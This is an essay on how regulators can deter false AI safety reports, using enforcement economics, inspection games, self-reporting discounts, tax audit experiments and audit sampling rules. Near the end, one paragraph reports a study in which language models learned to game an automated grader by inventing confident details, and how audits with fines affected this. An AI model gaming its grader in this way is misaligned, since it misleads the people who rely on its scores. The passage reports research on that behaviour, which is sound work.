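For risk-neutral offenders, only the product of probability and penalty affects behaviour. An authority can therefore halve the number of checks and double the fine without changing what anyone does, which halves the cost of checking. It can then repeat the step. Becker concluded that, if nothing else mattered, the cheapest policy would be to bring the probability as close to zero as possible and raise the penalty enough to compensate. At an audit probability of 1 percent, a fine of $10 billion would deter the developer in the example, even if the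 developer kept the gain.

Polinsky and Shavell (2005) state this result exactly in their survey of the field, *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*. The best fine for a risk-neutral offender is everything the offender owns, because at any lower fine the state could save money by raising the fine and checking less. Becker thought the same trade-off might explain why Britain and America in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished criminals severely but caught few of them. Longer sentences seemed to cost nothing, while police and judges were a visible expense.

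Much of this literature weighs the offender's gain against the harm to others, because some offences do more good than harm. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a firm that could avoid polluting only at a cost greater than the damage the pollution would cause. Kaplow's *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines* (1989) uses tax evasion as an example of an act that society would want to deter entirely. False safety reports belong in the same class, because it is hard to think of one that would do the public more good than harm.

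Becker's result depends on several assumptions, and he questioned some of them himself. One is that a company can pay whatever it is fined. A $10 billion fine would deter a company worth $200 million no more than a $200 million fine would, so the regulator would have to audit half of the company's reports, as in the table. A large frontier developer, which has revenue of more than $500 million a year, could probably pay a fine in the low hundreds of millions. A fine big enough to close the company would also hurt its customers and employees, and officials might hesitate to impose it.

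Limited assets are also a reason to punish the false report itself instead of waiting for a disaster. Polinsky and Shavell describe a firm that stores chemicals in a substandard tank with a 10 percent chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of damage. The state can deter the firm with a $10 million fine after a rupture or a $1 million fine for using the tank, but the firm may be able to pay only the smaller one. A catastrophe caused by an AI model could easily do more damage than its developer could pay for. A fine for lying about the risk can deter the developer even if it is much smaller, as long as someone checks the reports.

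Examiners sometimes accuse honest companies by mistake. This weakens deterrence, as Polinsky and Shavell show, because a company that may be fined anyway has less to gain from honesty. Suppose the fine is $200 million and examiners wrongly find 10 percent of the honest reports they audit to be false. If the developer keeps the gain, the audit probability needed to deter it rises from 50 to 62.5 percent. At that rate, an honest developer faces an expected fine of $12.5 million for each report.

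Raising the fine to $10 billion would let the regulator reduce the audit probability to 1.25 percent. The honest developer's expected fine would still be $12.5 million, but it would now come from a 1 in 800 chance of losing $10 billion. A risk-neutral company would be indifferent to the change, so in the model mistakes alone do not overturn Becker's result. Most people, however, would much prefer a smaller fine with a higher chance of having to pay it. Polinsky and Shavell point out that honest people often far outnumber offenders, so sparing them this risk can justify a much smaller fine.

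The fear of wrongful punishment can also make safety reports less informative. Polinsky and Shavell find that people often take excessive precautions when a court might misjudge whether they met a standard. A developer's precaution could be to report as little as possible. If it faced a ruinous fine for one wrong number, perhaps caused by a faulty script that dropped three test runs, it would have good reason to replace its numbers with vague assurances that nobody could prove false.

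Very large fines are also out of proportion to small offences. If every falsehood brings the maximum fine, a company that has already exaggerated how many languages its safety filter covers faces no larger fine if it also hides a failed test on biological weapons. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1970) introduced the term marginal deterrence for the incentive to commit a lesser offence instead of a greater one. A regulator preserves that incentive only if it keeps fines for small falsehoods well below the maximum.

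Becker himself raised the objection that judges and juries may refuse to convict when they think a punishment is excessive. If doubling the fine halves the chance that a court imposes it, the expected penalty stays the same. Offenders facing larger fines may also work harder to avoid detection, for example by keeping fewer records. Becker added that society may dislike the unequal treatment that rare punishment produces. With a 1 percent audit probability, one company might pay $10 billion while 99 others that told the same lie paid nothing.

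In Becker's model, people who dislike risk respond more to a given percentage increase in the penalty than to the same percentage increase in the probability of detection, while people who like risk respond more to the probability. Many judges believed that certainty of detection matters more than severity of punishment. If they were right, which is an empirical question, the model implies that offenders like risk.

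Risk aversion can weaken the case for rare audits and huge fines. Polinsky and Shavell find that when offenders are risk-averse and the law punishes everyone who causes harm, whether or not they were at fault, the best fine is generally below the maximum and the authority should check more often. They count the burden of living with the risk as well as losses of income. Becker's basic calculation counted only losses of income, and he concluded that risk aversion strengthens the case for rare audits and huge fines because risk-averse people especially fear huge fines.

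A company whose shareholders hold many other investments is probably close to risk-neutral about moderate sums, but its managers may not be. An executive whose bonus depends on releasing a model this quarter, and who expects to leave before any audit, gets most of the gain from misreporting and bears little of the loss. A company about to run out of money also has little to lose, since it may fail anyway. Raising the fine from $1 billion to $10 billion would hardly affect either, but a high chance of an audit before the release might.

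Rare audits are attractive mainly because they save money, but the savings matter far less when auditing AI developers than when auditing taxpayers. The IRS could not audit 83 percent of 165 million returns. A regulator of ten developers could audit them all every year for $20 million if each audit cost $2 million. If each developer filed one report a year and the audit probability were 1 percent, the regulator would conduct only about one audit a decade across the whole industry. For so few companies, frequent audits with fines that courts would impose seem better than rare ones.

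### Will the regulator carry out the audits it announced?

The calculations so far assume that the regulator audits as often as it says it will. Suppose it announces that it will audit 70 percent of reports, just above the 67 percent needed when the developer forfeits its gain. The developer believes the announcement and reports honestly. The regulator then expects the report to be true, so a $2 million audit would probably find nothing. It has other uses for the money and is tempted to skip the audit, and a developer that foresees this will lie.

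Game theorists call this situation an inspection game, and they studied early versions of it in the 1960s to help design arms control treaties. Suppose the regulator values exposing a false report at $40 million, and an audit that costs $2 million exposes a false report half the time. The audit is then worth its cost only if the report has at least a 10 percent chance of being false. The regulator would stop auditing if the developer lied less often than that, but would audit everything if the developer lied more often, and the developer would then no longer gain from lying.

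In the only stable outcome, the developer and the regulator both choose at random. The developer lies 10 percent of the time, which makes the regulator indifferent between auditing and not auditing. The regulator audits 67 percent of the time, which makes the developer indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Real companies don't decide at random, but the 10 percent can stand for the share of reports that turn out to be false over many years.

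A regulator that could commit to its announced audit rate would audit 70 percent of reports, spend an average of $1.4 million per report, and receive no false ones. Without that ability, it would spend only slightly less, about $1.3 million per report, and one report in ten would be false.

When the regulator cannot commit to an audit probability, a larger fine makes enforcement cheaper but does not make the developer more honest. If the fine doubles to $200 million, the developer becomes indifferent between lying and reporting truthfully at an audit probability of 40 percent, so the regulator audits less. The developer still lies 10 percent of the time, because that rate depends only on the cost of an audit, the detection probability and the value of exposing a lie. This result assumes that the regulator doesn't care about revenue from fines. If it did, a larger fine would make audits more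 worthwhile and the result would be different.

In a well-known 1979 model by the economist Robert Townsend, the inspector can commit in advance to inspecting. A lender must pay for an inspection to see how a borrower's business has done. They agree that the borrower will repay a fixed sum, and that the lender will inspect whenever the borrower claims to be unable to pay. The borrower then gains nothing from a false claim, so every inspection confirms the borrower's claim. The lender would therefore rather save the expense, and the arrangement works only because the contract obliges the lender to inspect.

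Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png extended this work in 1989. They found that an inspector who can commit to a policy in advance does better by inspecting at random than by inspecting every suspicious case, and should reward people whom an inspection shows to be honest. According to Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), this research also generally finds that efficient auditing combines the heaviest penalties for lying with no penalty for telling the truth, and concentrates audits on the reports that lead to the lowest payments.

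A tax authority following this advice would focus its audits on returns that declare little income. Similarly, an AI regulator would focus on the most reassuring safety reports, such as those that declare no incidents and no dangerous capabilities. It could still select reports at random, but give these a higher audit probability than the rest.

Legislators can commit a regulator to auditing by making audits compulsory, as Illinois will do annually from 2028, although auditors could still be tempted to economise by sampling fewer records. A regulator can also make skipping audits embarrassing by publishing the planned number in advance and the completed number afterwards. It also needs a secure budget, because a promise to audit is not very credible if the legislature can dismiss the auditors the following year.

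Measuring how many reports are false gives a regulator another reason to carry out the audits it has promised, since even an audit that finds nothing improves the estimate. If the regulator considers that information worth the $2 million, it will audit a developer even when it is confident that the developer told the truth. Random audits for measurement can therefore make a threat of audits more believable, as long as they are frequent enough to matter and the regulator fines the companies it catches.

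### Lower penalties for companies that report themselves

So far, the developer's only choice has been whether to lie. But a developer has often already broken a rule, for example by skipping a safety test that its own framework requires, and must decide whether to admit it. Kaplow and Shavell studied what happens when offenders can report themselves and receive a certain but smaller penalty than they would face if caught.

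Suppose the regulator audits 30 percent of developers, examiners detect half of the violations at those developers, and the fine is $100 million. A developer that skips a required safety test and says nothing faces an expected fine of 0.3 × 0.5 × $100 million, or $15 million. Now suppose the regulator lets any developer that confesses before an audit settle for slightly less than $15 million. A risk-neutral developer that has skipped the test will accept. Skipping the test still costs almost exactly as much as before, so the offer hardly weakens deterrence.

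The regulator benefits because it does not have to examine the companies that confess. If 20 of 100 companies had skipped the test and confessed, it would carry out 24 audits instead of 30. Companies that dislike risk benefit too, because they exchange a small chance of a very large fine for a certain, moderate one. Kaplow and Shavell prove that adding self-reporting to any enforcement scheme without it can produce the same behaviour at a lower enforcement cost. They count only the cost of examinations, so the cost of processing confessions would reduce the saving.

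A regulator of ten companies would gain little from doing six fewer audits in 100. It would probably gain more from the information in confessions. If a developer confesses in March that it skipped a test, the regulator can ask for the test in April, whereas an audit might not uncover the omission until the model had been in use for a year, if at all.

In several fields, American law already treats people better if they report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell mention that a company that fails to report a release of hazardous substances can face fines or imprisonment on top of any penalty for the release. Hit-and-run laws generally make it a crime for a driver not to report an accident. Federal sentencing guidelines also specify harsher treatment for organisations that do not report their offences. Friehe (2006), in *Fairness and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, observes that offenders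 who come forward often receive lighter punishments.

New York's AI law shows why the size of the discount for confessing matters. It sets separate maximum fines, equal in size, for departing from a safety framework and for lying about it. Suppose the state always imposed the maximum. A developer that had skipped a step in its framework would pay one fine if it confessed and two if the state caught it lying, so lying would cost less on average unless the chance of being caught was at least 50 percent. If examiners detected half of such violations in the developers they audited, the state would have to audit every developer to reach that threshold.

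If companies that confessed paid only a fifth of the maximum penalty, they would come forward once their chance of being caught reached 10 percent, which means an audit probability of 20 percent. At that audit rate, a developer that kept quiet would also face an expected penalty of a fifth of the maximum, so the discount would not make skipping the step more attractive. The law sets a maximum rather than a fixed penalty, so the state could probably offer this discount without new legislation.

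The discount for confessing has to end before a company learns that the regulator has selected it for an audit. Otherwise every company could stay silent and confess only if selected. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, people who confess pay before any examination could take place.

The model also assumes that people know what they have done. A large company may not know that an engineer skipped a test, and if confessing costs money, its managers have some reason not to look. Confession may also have costs that the regulator doesn't control, such as lawsuits and lost customers. If these costs exceed the expected penalty for silence, the company will not confess even if the regulator waives the fine.

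Self-reporting also makes the commitment problem worse. If the scheme works perfectly, every company that broke the rules has confessed, and only innocent companies are left to audit. Kaplow and Shavell note that if examiners make mistakes, everyone who pays the higher penalty for a false report is therefore innocent. The regulator must still audit companies it believes to be honest, because the next company to break a rule will confess only if it expects an audit.

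## Do people and firms report more truthfully when audits are more likely?

People and firms mostly report more truthfully when audits are more likely, but the effects are modest and appear mainly where taxpayers could otherwise hide something. Comparing places with many audits to places with few can mislead. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, point out that audit rates respond to cheating as well as influencing it. If a tax authority sends more auditors to a dishonest district, the audits will look useless or even harmful. The best studies avoid this problem because an authority varied the audit probability at random, so the groups were alike to begin with. Others rely on audit rates that changed for reasons unrelated to honesty, such as a budget cut.

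### Letters that announced an audit

In January 1995, the Minnesota Department of Revenue wrote to 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers that it would closely examine the state and federal returns they were about to file. If it found irregularities, it might review earlier years too. *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman, 1996) compared the recipients with a control group of 3,449 taxpayers who received no letter.

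Among people with incomes of up to $100,000, who made up 97 percent of taxpayers, the letter raised reported income by an average of $1,131 and state tax by $87, or about 6 percent. The sample included extra people from groups that seemed likely to cheat. When Coleman reweighted it to match the whole population, the increases fell to $573 and $41, and neither was statistically significant. The balance people still owed when they filed, a more precise measure, rose by $51, which was statistically significant. The letter therefore probably had a small effect on ordinary taxpayers.

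A higher chance of audit raised tax payments more among people with business or farm income that no employer withheld tax from. They paid $186 more than similar people in the control group, an increase of almost 10 percent, while everyone else paid only $36 more. Christian, Slemrod and Blumenthal (2001), in *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, found no statistically significant effect on people who had neither business nor farm income and paid no estimated tax.

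Taxpayers with incomes above $100,000 seem to have reacted the other way. In *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance*, Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (1998) report that the income these taxpayers declared fell sharply relative to the control group. They suggest that these taxpayers treated the audit as a negotiation. A wealthy person with a good accountant might expect an examiner to find some problems and then settle, and so might start with a low figure. Normally a very low figure also risks attracting an audit, but that risk doesn't deter someone who is certain to be audited.

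The evidence for this perverse response is weak. The high-income group contained only 582 people, including controls, and their incomes varied greatly from year to year. Coleman estimated that reported income fell by an average of $1,945, but the standard error was almost $30,000, too large to tell whether the letter raised or lowered reported income on average. A test that ranks the changes, which limits the influence of extreme cases, did find a significant decline. But 21 percent of the high earners who got the letter declared certain additional kinds of income, compared with 13 percent of the controls, so some of them became more forthcoming.

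Kleven and colleagues describe a much larger experiment that the Danish tax agency ran in 2007 and 2008. The agency drew a sample of about 42,800 taxpayers and audited half of them without warning, checking every item on their returns. It did not audit the other half, even when a return looked suspicious. The next year, the audited group increased its reported net income by about 2,550 kroner (roughly $500) more than the unaudited group did. That was 45 percent of the amount the audits had uncovered. Over 90 percent of the increase came from income that no third party reports.

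The agency did not tell people they had been selected at random. Kleven and colleagues think the audits made people believe they were more likely to be caught. Danish inspectors contact taxpayers only when they suspect something, so people who learned of their audit had usually been questioned about a suspected problem. A company that knows a regulator picked it at random would have no reason to expect another audit sooner than before, although it would learn how much the examiners can find.

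In the second stage, a month before the filing deadline, the agency told one third of the employees in both groups by letter that it would certainly audit their returns, and another third that it would audit half of the people in their group. The rest received no letter. Danish taxpayers get a return already filled in with information from employers, banks and others, and can correct it. The letters raised the share who made corrections from 13.4 percent to 15.0 percent, and almost all of the extra corrections increased taxable income.

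The letter announcing that an audit was certain had a stronger effect than the one announcing a 50 percent chance. This is good evidence that the probability of an audit matters in itself, since both groups received nearly identically worded letters from the tax agency.

The increase was only 1.65 percentage points, even though the letters threatened audit probabilities of 50 and 100 percent. This may be partly because the agency left the self-employed out of this stage for practical reasons, and employees have little income that the agency doesn't already know about. Kleven and colleagues add that inspectors have little hard information about self-reported income, so even an audit that is sure to happen may have only a modest chance of detecting underreporting.

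Random audits can also change how people account for money they spend. In a 2007 study of more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, the economist Benjamin Olken raised the probability of a government audit from 4 percent to 100 percent in randomly chosen villages. Independent engineers estimated what each road should have cost, and Olken compared their estimates with the villages' reported costs. The higher audit probability reduced missing spending, the gap between the two, by eight percentage points. Because he measured this gap separately from the government's audits, he could tell whether behaviour had improved without relying on the auditors' findings. An AI regulator would need a similar independent check, such as rerunning a sample of safety tests, to know whether its audits were making reports more accurate.

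### Effects on people who are not audited

Audits raise tax revenue in three ways. The direct effect is the extra tax the authority collects on the return it examined. The specific indirect effect is the change in what the audited person reports in later years, which the first stage of the Danish experiment measured. The general indirect effect is the change in what everyone else reports because they have heard about audits or expect one. This effect could be the largest, since most people are never audited, but it is also the hardest to measure.

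In *The Comprehensive General Indirect Effect of Auditing Individual Income Tax Returns*, a working draft from the IRS and the research organisation MITRE, Plumley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) used the IRS's random audits to measure misreporting on returns for 2006 to 2015. They then tested whether misreporting was higher among types of taxpayer whose audit rates had fallen three years earlier. They chose a three-year delay because audits take time to start and finish, and people learn about them gradually from accountants, relatives and colleagues.

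A one-percentage-point fall in the audit rate was associated with an extra $392 of misreporting per tax return on income with little or no third-party information, compared with $36 on wages. The overall audit rate fell from 0.92 percent for 2009 to 0.52 percent for 2014. By this estimate, a cut of that size would add about $160 of misreporting to each return with business, rental or similar income.

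On average, a dollar spent on audits brought in about $3 directly and another $5 indirectly. The draft also gives an indirect figure of $20, which comes from applying the relationship found in 2011 to 2015 to the whole period. The IRS was also cutting other enforcement in those later years, so the higher figure may include effects that audits didn't cause. With a two-year delay instead of three, the indirect return falls to about $3.

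Even the $5 estimate is uncertain, because it depends on changes in audit rates over time and the model does not separately control for everything else that changed from year to year. The researchers argue that tight budgets drove the fall in audit rates, and that misreporting today cannot affect the audit rate of three years ago. This rules out reverse causation, but if taxpayers became less honest for an unrelated reason over the same period, the estimate would be too high. The researchers also plan to refine how they define the audit rate, so the figures may change.

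Earlier estimates of indirect revenue range from two to eleven times the direct revenue, and two other studies had mixed results. The draft's main estimate is at the low end of that range.

Higher audit rates were unexpectedly associated with more overclaiming of deductions and credits, by about $95 per return for each. Plumley and colleagues suspect that some taxpayers reported their income more honestly but made up the loss elsewhere on the return. The pattern disappears in the second half of the period, so it may not be reliable. If it is real, an authority that looked only at reported income would overstate how much its audits had improved honesty.

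Auditing the rich may bring in the most money per dollar spent. The Journal of Accountancy summarises a study of about 710,000 in-person audits between 2010 and 2014 by researchers at Harvard, the University of Sydney and the Treasury. An extra dollar spent on auditing people in the top tenth of incomes brought in more than $12, compared with $5 for people below the median, and deterrence accounted for much of the difference. Rich, well-advised taxpayers therefore do respond to audits, despite the Minnesota result.

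### When an audit makes reporting worse

After an audit, a person may conclude that evasion is risky, or that the examiners are easy to fool. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) compared self-employed Americans whom the IRS had audited with similar people it had not. Its data for 2014 cover about 380,000 people, of whom just over 3,000 were audited face to face and almost 14,000 by post.

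| Type of audit | Audit began before the next return | Audit began after the next return |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face | Reported tax up 42% | Reported tax up 21% |
| By post | Down 3% in the first year and 6% in the second | Up 26% |

These were targeted audits, so the comparison is less reliable than the Danish one. Beer and colleagues matched the groups on more than 200 characteristics, including the IRS's risk scores, and found similar patterns for returns from 2010 to 2013. Selection bias could still have affected the results.

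The damage from early postal audits was small, at $71 in the first year and $127 in the second, but about 85 percent of American audits of individuals in 2023 were postal. This is mainly because a postal audit costs $564 on average, while a face-to-face audit costs $6,418.

Beer and colleagues could not establish why early postal audits backfired. In some laboratory experiments, people cheat more just after an audit because they think another one is unlikely to follow soon. Many people may also not realise that a letter asking for receipts is an audit. In a survey of people the IRS had audited by post, most said they had not been audited. But neither explanation shows why postal audits that began later had a strong positive effect.

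Audits did not backfire in a randomised trial by Kotsadam, Løyland and colleagues (2024). Some taxpayers who had claimed large deductions got a postal audit, while others got only a letter encouraging them to reconsider. Both the audit and the letter reduced the deductions people claimed that year and the next. The audit reduced them by about five times as much as the letter and cost about five times as much. Postal audits can therefore improve reporting, at least when they concern one kind of item that the taxpayer can easily correct.

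An audit's effect also depends on what the examiners find. *The Deterrence Effect of Real-World Operational Tax Audits* reports that audits led to a lasting increase in reported income, except among taxpayers for whom the authority assessed no additional income. Some of those taxpayers were presumably honest. Others may have underreported their income and concluded that examiners would miss it again. An AI developer could draw the same conclusion if auditors missed a false claim about its safeguards, in which case a quick review of its paperwork might be worse than no review.

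### Is it better to raise the chance of an audit or the penalty?

The Minnesota, Danish and Indonesian experiments varied the audit probability but not the penalty, so they can't show which of the two deters more. Most direct comparisons come from laboratories, where volunteers earn money, declare some of it and face simulated audits. Tax Notes cites a 2007 meta-analysis of 20 experiments, which found that raising either the fine or the audit probability increases compliance. It also cites a 2019 review that found audit risk to be the stronger deterrent.

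*Does the Sole Description of a Tax Authority Affect Tax Evasion?* reports a laboratory experiment in which the size of the fine made little difference to compliance. Compliance averaged 82 percent when the fine was half of the evaded amount, 84 percent when it equalled that amount and 85 percent when it was double. However, participants took home an average of only 2.53 euros, and one randomly chosen round out of 20 determined their pay. Because the fines amounted to a few cents, the result is weak evidence about the effect of a $100 million fine.

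For taxes, Becker's theory predicts the finding that audits deter more than penalties, even though a risk-neutral offender in that theory cares only about the expected penalty. At the standard American penalty of 20 percent, a taxpayer caught hiding $1,000 of tax pays the $1,000 plus a $200 penalty. Doubling the audit probability doubles the expected cost of cheating, while doubling the penalty rate raises it by only 17 percent, because the total payment rises from $1,200 to $1,400.

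The same holds for a developer that must give up what it gained from a false report. In the earlier example of a $50 million gain and a $100 million fine, a developer that is caught loses $150 million. Doubling the audit probability doubles the expected loss, while doubling the fine raises it by two thirds. If the developer could keep its gain, either change would double the expected loss. A regulator that can take away the profits of a false report therefore has more reason to spend money on frequent audits.

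Comparing the effect of more frequent audits with that of larger fines requires holding the expected penalty constant. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), published in October 2026, reports an experiment that did this with language models. The researchers trained small models to earn high scores from an automated grader that the models could learn to exploit, for example by inventing confident details. In a random share of cases, a more reliable grader replaced the score and imposed a fine if the original score had been much too high. Without audits, judges preferred the trained model's answers to those it gave before this training 66.6 percent of the time. The figure was 67.2 percent when 2 percent of answers were audited with very large fines, and 71.4 percent when 20 percent were audited with fines a tenth of the size. The rare audits with large fines still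 halved the share of the gain in score that better answers did not justify. But trained models are weak evidence about companies. A company can read about a fine in a statute and decide not to risk it, whereas these models learned only from the fines they had received, and the researchers think that a few enormous fines made the training erratic. The experiment also measured the quality of answers, not the honesty of reports, and the researchers make no claim about real regulators.

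On balance, the evidence favours raising the audit probability, but it is too weak to justify doing so on its own. The practical problems with very large fines are a better reason for an AI regulator to rely on frequent audits.

### What carries over to a few large companies

Most of this research concerns individuals. The closest evidence on large corporations comes from a 2012 study of American public companies by Jeffrey Hoopes, Devan Mescall and Jeffrey Pittman. They estimated that raising a company's audit probability from 19 to 37 percent increased the share of profit it paid in tax by nearly two percentage points, or about 7 percent more tax. According to Plumley and colleagues, Hoopes and his co-authors also surveyed corporate tax executives and found that many track past audit rates.

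Large companies therefore seem to respond to audit probabilities, even when they already face far more audits than individuals do. However, the study is observational, and a company can pay more tax without having lied before. It may have stopped using an aggressive but arguably lawful scheme that it expected an examiner to challenge. An AI developer might similarly replace a generous interpretation of a test result with a more cautious one. That would make safety reports more reliable, but it wouldn't show that audits would stop a company willing to fabricate a result.

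The general indirect effect would be much less useful to an AI regulator. When the IRS audits one return in 200, the other 199 taxpayers may hear about it and become more careful, whereas a regulator that audits three of ten developers has only seven others to influence. Developers would hear about audits faster than taxpayers do, since the developers' lawyers would probably know every outcome within weeks. But most of the benefit would still have to come from the companies the regulator audited.

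If a regulator audited every developer every year, as Illinois will require from 2028, each developer would know that an audit was coming, as Minnesota's high earners did. A developer might then expect to negotiate with the auditor, and so make the most favourable claims it could defend in its safety report. The penalty should therefore depend on the report as filed, so that a developer can't avoid it by conceding a point after an auditor raises it. Random selection would still be useful for choosing which claims to check.

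The results might also depend on the auditor's independence. The tax examiners in these studies worked for the government, while developers in Illinois will hire their own auditors. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, changing how auditors were chosen and paid made their reports more truthful.

Audits changed behaviour most where people had something to hide and some reason to think an examiner could find it. Threatening to check a developer's test scores against its stored results might therefore work better than threatening to check whether staff tried hard enough to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. A developer might respond by reporting its scores accurately and exaggerating in the parts of the report that are harder to check, as some American taxpayers may have done on their tax returns.

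The letters in Minnesota and Denmark arrived before people filed, so they could still change what they reported. A regulator could do the same by telling every developer, a month before its report is due, that a random half of its claims will be examined. Developers would have time to look for mistakes, and they would have reason to check every claim because they wouldn't know which ones the regulator would examine. Reports would become more accurate even from companies that had never meant to mislead the regulator.

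The regulator would struggle to measure how much such a warning had achieved. Minnesota's statisticians calculated that they needed about 1,600 taxpayers in the audit group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5 percent increase in tax paid. No experiment on ten companies could come close to that precision. The regulator could instead announce different audit probabilities for different kinds of claim and compare how many proved false. But if developers moved their exaggerations into the claims less likely to be audited, the comparison would make the audits look more effective than they were.

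## How do financial auditors judge a whole set of records from a sample?

Financial auditors usually judge one company at a time, using small samples. A company may make a million payments in a year, and its auditor may examine 60 of them before deciding whether to rely on the records of the rest. Many audits once covered every transaction, but American companies became too large for this early in the twentieth century, according to *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Auditors long had little guidance on how many items to check. In 1955, the institute published the sample sizes that several accountants thought necessary for the same case study, and found no clear pattern in them. It accepted statistical methods in 1962.

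An auditor tests whether a figure that the company has already reported is substantially correct, whereas the IRS samples returns to estimate an unknown total. Like the auditor, a regulator checking a safety report would be testing claims that the developer has already made.

### The American and international rules

Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises them. Auditors in many other countries follow its counterpart, International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 530. New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) reissued the international text in 2026 as *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 530, Audit Sampling*.

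An amendment to AS 2315 takes effect on December 15, 2026, together with new quality-control rules for audit firms. The PCAOB (2026) kept that date when it revised the quality-control rules in September. The amendment changes only the paragraph on nonsampling risk, the risk of errors that would remain even if the auditor examined everything. That paragraph cites an older standard, which Accounting Today's *PCAOB postpones QC 1000 effective date* reports the board will withdraw on the same day. The amendment therefore probably just updates the reference.

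Both standards allow statistical and nonstatistical sampling. In statistical sampling, the auditor selects items at random and uses probability theory to evaluate the results. In nonstatistical sampling, she may rely on judgement for either step. For example, she may select items "haphazardly", without any system but trying to avoid conscious bias. Nobody can calculate an item's chance of selection in a haphazard sample, so she can't measure sampling risk, which is the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion because she examined only part of the records. Under AS 2315, a nonstatistical sample should ordinarily be about as large as a well-designed statistical one, or larger.

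An unlucky sample can lead an auditor to accept an account that contains a material error (incorrect acceptance) or to conclude that a sound account contains one (incorrect rejection). Auditors worry more about incorrect acceptance, because incorrect rejection usually leads to further work that reveals the mistake. A regulator that imposed fines based on a sample would have to take incorrect rejection more seriously than auditors do.

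The auditor must also decide how much error she can accept. Tolerable misstatement is the largest monetary error that an account could contain without making the company's financial statements materially wrong, after allowing for errors elsewhere. Controls are the procedures a company uses to prevent errors, such as requiring a manager to approve each payment. The tolerable rate is the highest share of failures at which the auditor will still rely on a control as planned. AS 2315 suggests 5 percent or less if she intends to rely on the control heavily and has no other tests of it, and 10 percent or more if she needs less assurance from the sample.

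A control can fail without causing an error in the accounts, since a payment that nobody approved may still have been proper. The share of payments with wrong amounts is therefore usually lower than the share without approval.

### Items too important to leave to chance

Before drawing a sample, the auditor sets aside the items for which she is unwilling to accept any sampling risk and examines all of them. Under AS 2315, these may include any item that could by itself contain an error as large as the tolerable misstatement. A random sample of 60 invoices out of 1,000 has a 94 percent chance of missing any particular invoice, which is unacceptable if that invoice alone could make the accounts materially wrong.

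The AICPA gives the example of a company that bought $2 million of buildings and equipment in a year. Five purchases for a factory expansion account for $1.6 million, and 400 small ones for the other $400,000. The auditor might examine all five large purchases and then consider whether to sample the small ones. Her decision should depend on the risk of a material error in the remaining $400,000, not on the 80 percent she has already examined.

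A small item can be a key item if it is risky. An auditor checking a warehouse might examine all of the most valuable products and all of those especially prone to damage, then sample the rest.

The auditor adds up the errors in key items without extrapolating from them, because she has examined every such item. Suppose she finds $10,000 of errors in the five large purchases and $500 in a random 40 of the 400 small ones. The sample covers a tenth of the small purchases, so she projects $5,000 of errors across all 400 and adds the $10,000, for an estimated total of $15,000.

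She can also divide the remaining items into strata, as the IRS does with tax returns, and sample each separately. This helps most when errors vary much more in some strata than in others. Suppose a company has 900 small invoices, whose errors have a standard deviation of $10, and 100 large ones, whose errors have a standard deviation of $300, with the same average error in both groups. A simple random sample of 100 invoices would estimate the total error to within about $18,000, at 95 percent confidence. A sample of 23 small invoices and 77 large ones would narrow this to about $5,000.

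### From errors in the sample to errors in the account

In an example from AS 2315, an auditor examines every twentieth item in a population of 1,000 and finds overstatements totalling $3,000 in those 50 items. She multiplies by 20 to project an overstatement of $60,000 across all 1,000.

This is the same as multiplying the average error, $60, by the number of items. Many auditors instead calculate the error as a share of the sample's recorded value and apply that rate to the recorded value of all the items. If the company recorded the 50 sampled items at $100,000 and all 1,000 at $1.6 million, the error rate is 3 percent and the projected error is $48,000. This projection is lower because the sampled items were larger than average.

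The auditor adds any errors from the key items to the projected misstatement and compares the total with the tolerable misstatement. A total above the tolerable misstatement is too high, and one below it may be too, because another sample might have given a higher figure. In AS 2315's example of a $1 million account with a tolerable misstatement of $50,000, a total of $10,000 leaves a comfortable margin, while one close to $50,000 does not. The standard leaves the cases in between to the auditor's judgement.

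The necessary margin depends partly on how the errors are spread. If one invoice accounts for the whole $3,000 error, the standard error of the $60,000 projection is about $58,000, so the projection is very imprecise. If all 50 invoices are overstated by $60 each, the true total is probably close to $60,000.

The auditor must also find out what caused the errors. A forged invoice for $50 may matter more than a typing error of $500, because whoever forged it may have forged others.

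If a company can't produce the documents for a selected item, ISA 530 requires the auditor to count the item as an error or a control failure unless a suitable alternative test is available. This prevents the company from improving its result by losing documents. AS 2315 has a similar rule for tests of controls.

### How many clean items are enough?

To test a control, the auditor counts failures instead of adding up money. Suppose managers failed to approve exactly 5 percent of a company's payments. A payment drawn at random then has a 95 percent chance of being clean, and two payments have a 0.95 × 0.95 chance of both being clean. If the population is large, the chance that all n payments in a sample are clean is

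(1 − rate)^n.

If 5 percent of payments fail the auditor's check, the chance that a random sample contains no failures is 5.1 percent for 58 payments and 4.8 percent for 59. A sample of 59 would therefore be clean less than one time in 20 if the true failure rate were 5 percent or higher, so statisticians say that 59 clean items support a rate below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. To support a rate below 1 percent with the same confidence, the auditor needs 299 clean items, because 0.99^299 is just under 5 percent.

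Dividing 3 by the rate gives almost the same answers, 60 and 300. To support a claim that a control fails less than once in 1,000 times, an auditor would need to check about 3,000 items and find no failures.

After a clean sample of 59, the probability that a control's failure rate is below 5 percent depends on how common bad controls were to begin with. Suppose nine companies in ten have a control that fails 5 percent of the time, and the tenth has one that never fails. About 30 percent of the clean samples would then come from companies with the bad control, so the probability would be about 70 percent. Auditors often interpret a 95 percent confidence level as a 95 percent probability, according to *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, a 2023 study of seven large British audit firms by their regulator, the Financial Reporting Council.

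AS 2315 gives an example in which an auditor tests 60 items and the tolerable failure rate is 5 percent. If none of the items fails, it treats the risk that the true rate exceeds 5 percent as acceptably low. If two fail, the auditor may conclude that this risk is too high, even though two in 60 is only 3.3 percent. This is because, in a large population, a control that fails 5 percent of the time would produce two or fewer failures in 42 percent of such samples.

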